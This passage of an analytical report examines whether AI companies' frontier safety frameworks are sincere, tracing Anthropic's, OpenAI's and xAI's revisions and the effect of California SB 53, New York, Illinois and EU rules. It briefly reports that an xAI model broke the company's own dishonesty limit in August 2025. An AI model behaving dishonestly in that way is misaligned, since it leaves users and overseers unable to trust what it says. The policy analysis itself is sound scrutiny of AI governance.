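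An unrevised framework might be a stable commitment, since there may be nothing to revise if the framework works and the company's models remain below its thresholds. Amazon has tested two models against its thresholds and strengthened its safeguards after the second test, apparently without needing to change its framework.

An unrevised framework might also be one that nobody uses. Someone has to apply a rule before they can discover that it is ambiguous or too expensive. Cohere's framework has no capability threshold, so the company would not have to reconsider one if it built a more powerful model. The five companies also mostly have less capable models than the early publishers, which makes it more likely that their rules have never been tested.

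Anthropic's second version shows that the company was using its framework. When Anthropic released it in October 2024, it disclosed several small breaches of its first policy, including a round of tests finished three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter one encouraged rushed work. This loosened the rule, but Anthropic would not have noticed a three-day delay unless it had been checking its own compliance.

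Other companies could provide similar evidence without revising their frameworks. Microsoft, for example, has committed to reviewing its framework every six months. If it published the result of each review, including those that led to no changes, outsiders could tell whether an unchanged framework had been reviewed or neglected.

### Whether retreat shows insincerity

The case against the early publishers is that they loosened their promises just as keeping them was becoming burdensome. Anthropic met its stronger safeguards while it could do so at what it called "reasonable costs", then withdrew the promises it expected to be too burdensome. It acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals continued. If early adoption showed a lasting willingness to accept such burdens, Anthropic, which published first, should have kept its promise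 longer than most other companies.

The case in their favour is that a company does not need to withdraw a purely symbolic promise. It can leave the policy unused, as with the executive pay plans. Anthropic could also have kept its promise and relied on the exception, or made its future safeguards easy to meet, since it had left most of them undefined. Anthropic says it rejected the second option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. It publicly withdrew the promise even though this was certain to attract criticism, which suggests that people inside the company expected the promise to bind them.

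A promise can become a burden even if the company never meant to keep it. California can now fine large developers for violating their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to remove promises they might break. The law probably explains less of Anthropic's rewrite than the timing suggests, because the company has a separate document for its legal obligations. Breaking a well-known promise would also have damaged Anthropic's reputation, whatever its motive for making it. The retreat is therefore better evidence that the promise had begun to matter than that Anthropic had always intended to keep it.

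Anthropic may also have been sincere in 2023 and later changed its mind. It had hoped that governments would be helping to coordinate the strongest safeguards by the time its models became very dangerous. A company that made a promise on that assumption could honestly reconsider when the help did not come, but it could also have known from the start that the assumption was convenient.

Outsiders could check Anthropic's explanation if its rivals adopted stricter limits. If Anthropic withdrew the promise because rivals would not match it, it should then be willing to accept stricter limits too. Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to matching its rivals' safeguards in that case, and to delaying its own highly capable models until it has done so.

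## When the law requires publication

Since January 2026, California law has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework. Publishing on time is therefore almost no evidence of motive, because a company that cares only about appearances faces the same penalty for not publishing as a sincere one. A better clue is which promises a company puts in the required framework, where the state can fine it for breaking them, and which it puts only in a voluntary policy.

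### What the laws require

Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, explain that California's law, SB 53, applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have stricter duties. The main one, listed in *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) from the law firm Morrison Foerster, is to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. They must also review it at least once a year.

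The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, but the company decides where to set the thresholds. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said that a company need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not violate it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

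New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new state office will be able to write further rules. In Illinois, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a company that makes an important change to its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

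| Law | Duties apply from | Largest penalty | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No audit required |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | New office with power to make rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
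| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission can evaluate models |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 requires to publish. Several violations would cost more, though, and a public finding of guilt would be embarrassing.

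The EU's rules work less directly. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to do this. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter writes a framework for the European Commission, but may publish only a summary. The Code is stricter than SB 53 about content. In a passage METR quotes, it requires companies to define risk tiers that "are measurable", including at least one that the model has not reached.

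### Few new publishers

These laws mostly cover companies that already had frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the more ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. SB 53 replaced a bill that would have made developers liable for catastrophes. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the companies SB 53 covers "are basically already doing these things".

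The laws seem to have led Seoul signatories that already had a framework to publish a second document, but they don't seem to have led any of the eight without one to publish their first. Most of the eight probably fall outside the American laws because their revenue is too low or they have not trained a large enough model.

Mistral is the most surprising of the eight, because it is based in the EU and signed the Code. The Future of Life Institute still ranked it last for safety among the nine companies in its Summer 2026 index, but the institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. Mistral might also have given the Commission an unpublished framework. If so, the law would have led the company to adopt a framework but not to publish it.

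### Seoul compared with a legal duty

The date of a framework written for SB 53 mainly reflects when the legislature acted, as does the date of a reform that a state requires of its cities. Anthropic published its compliance framework 13 days before the law took effect, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that it was the first major developer to do so. xAI (2025) updated its framework two days before the law took effect and added a statement that it complied. Anthropic was first again, but both companies faced the same penalty, so its 11-day lead over xAI is not evidence that it cared more.

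The Seoul deadline falls between free choice and a legal duty. Governments had asked for the frameworks and set a date, but a company could decline to sign, and eight of the twenty that did sign published no framework without paying a fine. The invented example of 100 companies, half of them sincere, can be extended to include a law:

| Situation | Sincere companies that publish | Symbolic companies that publish | Chance that a publisher is sincere |
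|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice, with little to gain from publishing | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Public promise with a deadline | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| Legal duty with a penalty | 98% | 94% | 51% |

When the law requires publication, learning that a company has published barely changes an outsider's initial 50% estimate that it is sincere. Going beyond the law can be more informative. If 60% of sincere companies and 20% of symbolic ones add an expensive safeguard that the law does not require, a company that adds it has a 75% chance of being sincere. As with early publication, the safeguard is informative only if symbolic companies have little to gain from adding it.

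### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and it still has its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. When it announced the compliance framework in December 2025, Anthropic said the voluntary policy would reflect what it thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond or differed from the law.

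The compliance framework goes further than the voluntary policy in some respects. It covers cyberattacks, radiological weapons and nuclear weapons, all of which Anthropic removed from the voluntary policy two months later. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal, but suggest that Anthropic may no longer think these risks are likely to lead to catastrophe. Anyone who read only the voluntary policy would underestimate the range of dangers that Anthropic has to manage.

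Anthropic's voluntary policy goes further in explaining decisions. In it, Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, with its reasons for continuing to develop and release its models. The reports also cover models that only its staff use, if these pose significant extra risk. The policy includes a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a yearly outside review of whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures.

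Some of this disclosure is less voluntary than it looks. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's risk reports contain broadly the same information that SB 53 and the EU Code already expect companies to give regulators. Anthropic's main addition is making that information public.

Anthropic also argued in its December announcement that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. In February, it openly withdrew its promise to pause, making the change in its voluntary document. SB 53 may discourage quiet retreats, but a company can put its most demanding promises in voluntary documents that the law does not cover.

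### OpenAI's first legal dispute

OpenAI separated its documents after The Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged in February 2026 that the release of GPT-5.3-Codex violated both SB 53 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to Nolan, the case could have become the first test of the law, with possible fines in the millions. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

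The allegation treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding. In May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (Microsoft's framework has the same name) and designated that document as its framework under SB 53. This probably makes a future breach of the Preparedness Framework alone harder to punish under that law. OpenAI may have wanted this protection, but it also needed a document that met the EU's requirements, and the Preparedness Framework was not written in the EU's terms.

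Much of the new document's content is the same as the Preparedness Framework's. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI places a model in the second of three tiers if it meets the framework's test for "High". The third tier matches "Critical".

The documents differ more on when OpenAI would have to stop developing a model. In the compliance document, OpenAI rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high, but states no rule for halting development as explicit as the Preparedness Framework's for "Critical" models. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the compliance document.

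The EU Code also made OpenAI cover persuasion again, now called harmful manipulation, after the company had dropped it. In the compliance document, OpenAI sets out three tiers for each of the other dangers but none for this one, and calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release works better against manipulation than testing it beforehand. That may be right, but a company can also use this approach to cover a required subject while committing itself to very little.

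### xAI's single framework

xAI uses one document for both purposes, and has rewritten it twice as new legal duties approached. The December 2025 version, which xAI wrote for SB 53, kept its two numerical limits, on dangerous answers and on dishonesty. The June 2026 version uses the vocabulary of the EU Code and has neither limit.

In other ways the later version is stronger. xAI (2026) added harmful manipulation to the dangers it covers and promised a full risk assessment at least once a year. It also committed to continue developing or releasing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. In December xAI had said that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark revealed.

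But outsiders can no longer check xAI's decisions against its own numbers. The June text mentions risk tiers without defining them and benchmarks without naming them, although the Code calls for measurable tiers. xAI may have given the details to the Commission. The company also had a reason to remove the honesty limit, because one of its models had broken that limit in August 2025, before SB 53 made it punishable for a company not to follow its own framework.

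A law that punishes companies for breaking promises but lets them choose what to promise gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep their more ambitious promises in a separate document, while xAI had only one document. But xAI kept its limits for its first six months under California's SB 53, so that law alone does not explain why xAI removed them.

### Whether legal pressure makes policies real

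Some of the best evidence on whether legal pressure leads organisations to act on symbolic policies comes from pollution control. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 followed through after committing to regulate themselves.

Sites were more likely to follow through on their commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had a poor record of obeying the law. Sites that had committed without an explicit threat of punishment were also more likely to follow through. One plausible explanation is that threats bring in organisations that would otherwise have stayed out and have little interest in the policy.

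The second result somewhat supports the idea that the circumstances of adoption matter, but it does not distinguish early publishers from deadline publishers, because neither group faced an explicit threat of punishment. It is a better reason to expect less of documents that companies wrote only because a law required them.

The result about surveillance is less encouraging for California. Before SB 53 took effect, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex fits this description, since a small watchdog group raised it by comparing two documents that OpenAI had published.

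From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must report any material departures from the requirements, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

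These audits could help outsiders learn about companies that disclose little, such as Amazon or Microsoft. They would be less useful where a framework has few rules, because an auditor who checks whether a company has followed its own rules would find few breaches. The industrial sites, by contrast, had to meet pollution standards that they had not written.

### The White House Accord

In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to the US government. Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

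Like the Seoul commitments, the Accord combines a voluntary promise to a government with a fixed date. The six companies are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, NVIDIA and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The first three were early publishers of safety frameworks, and the other three were deadline publishers. If the six hired auditors in a random order, there would be a one in twenty chance that all three early publishers did so before any of the others.

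Even that order would be weak evidence of sincerity. Anthropic already has a yearly outside review of its procedures, so it has less to arrange. All six may also want an auditor in place before Illinois requires one. The standards are due a month after the auditors, so a company that meets the first deadline could hire a firm before anyone has settled what the firm should check. Better evidence would be how much access each company gives its auditor and whether it publishes unfavorable findings.
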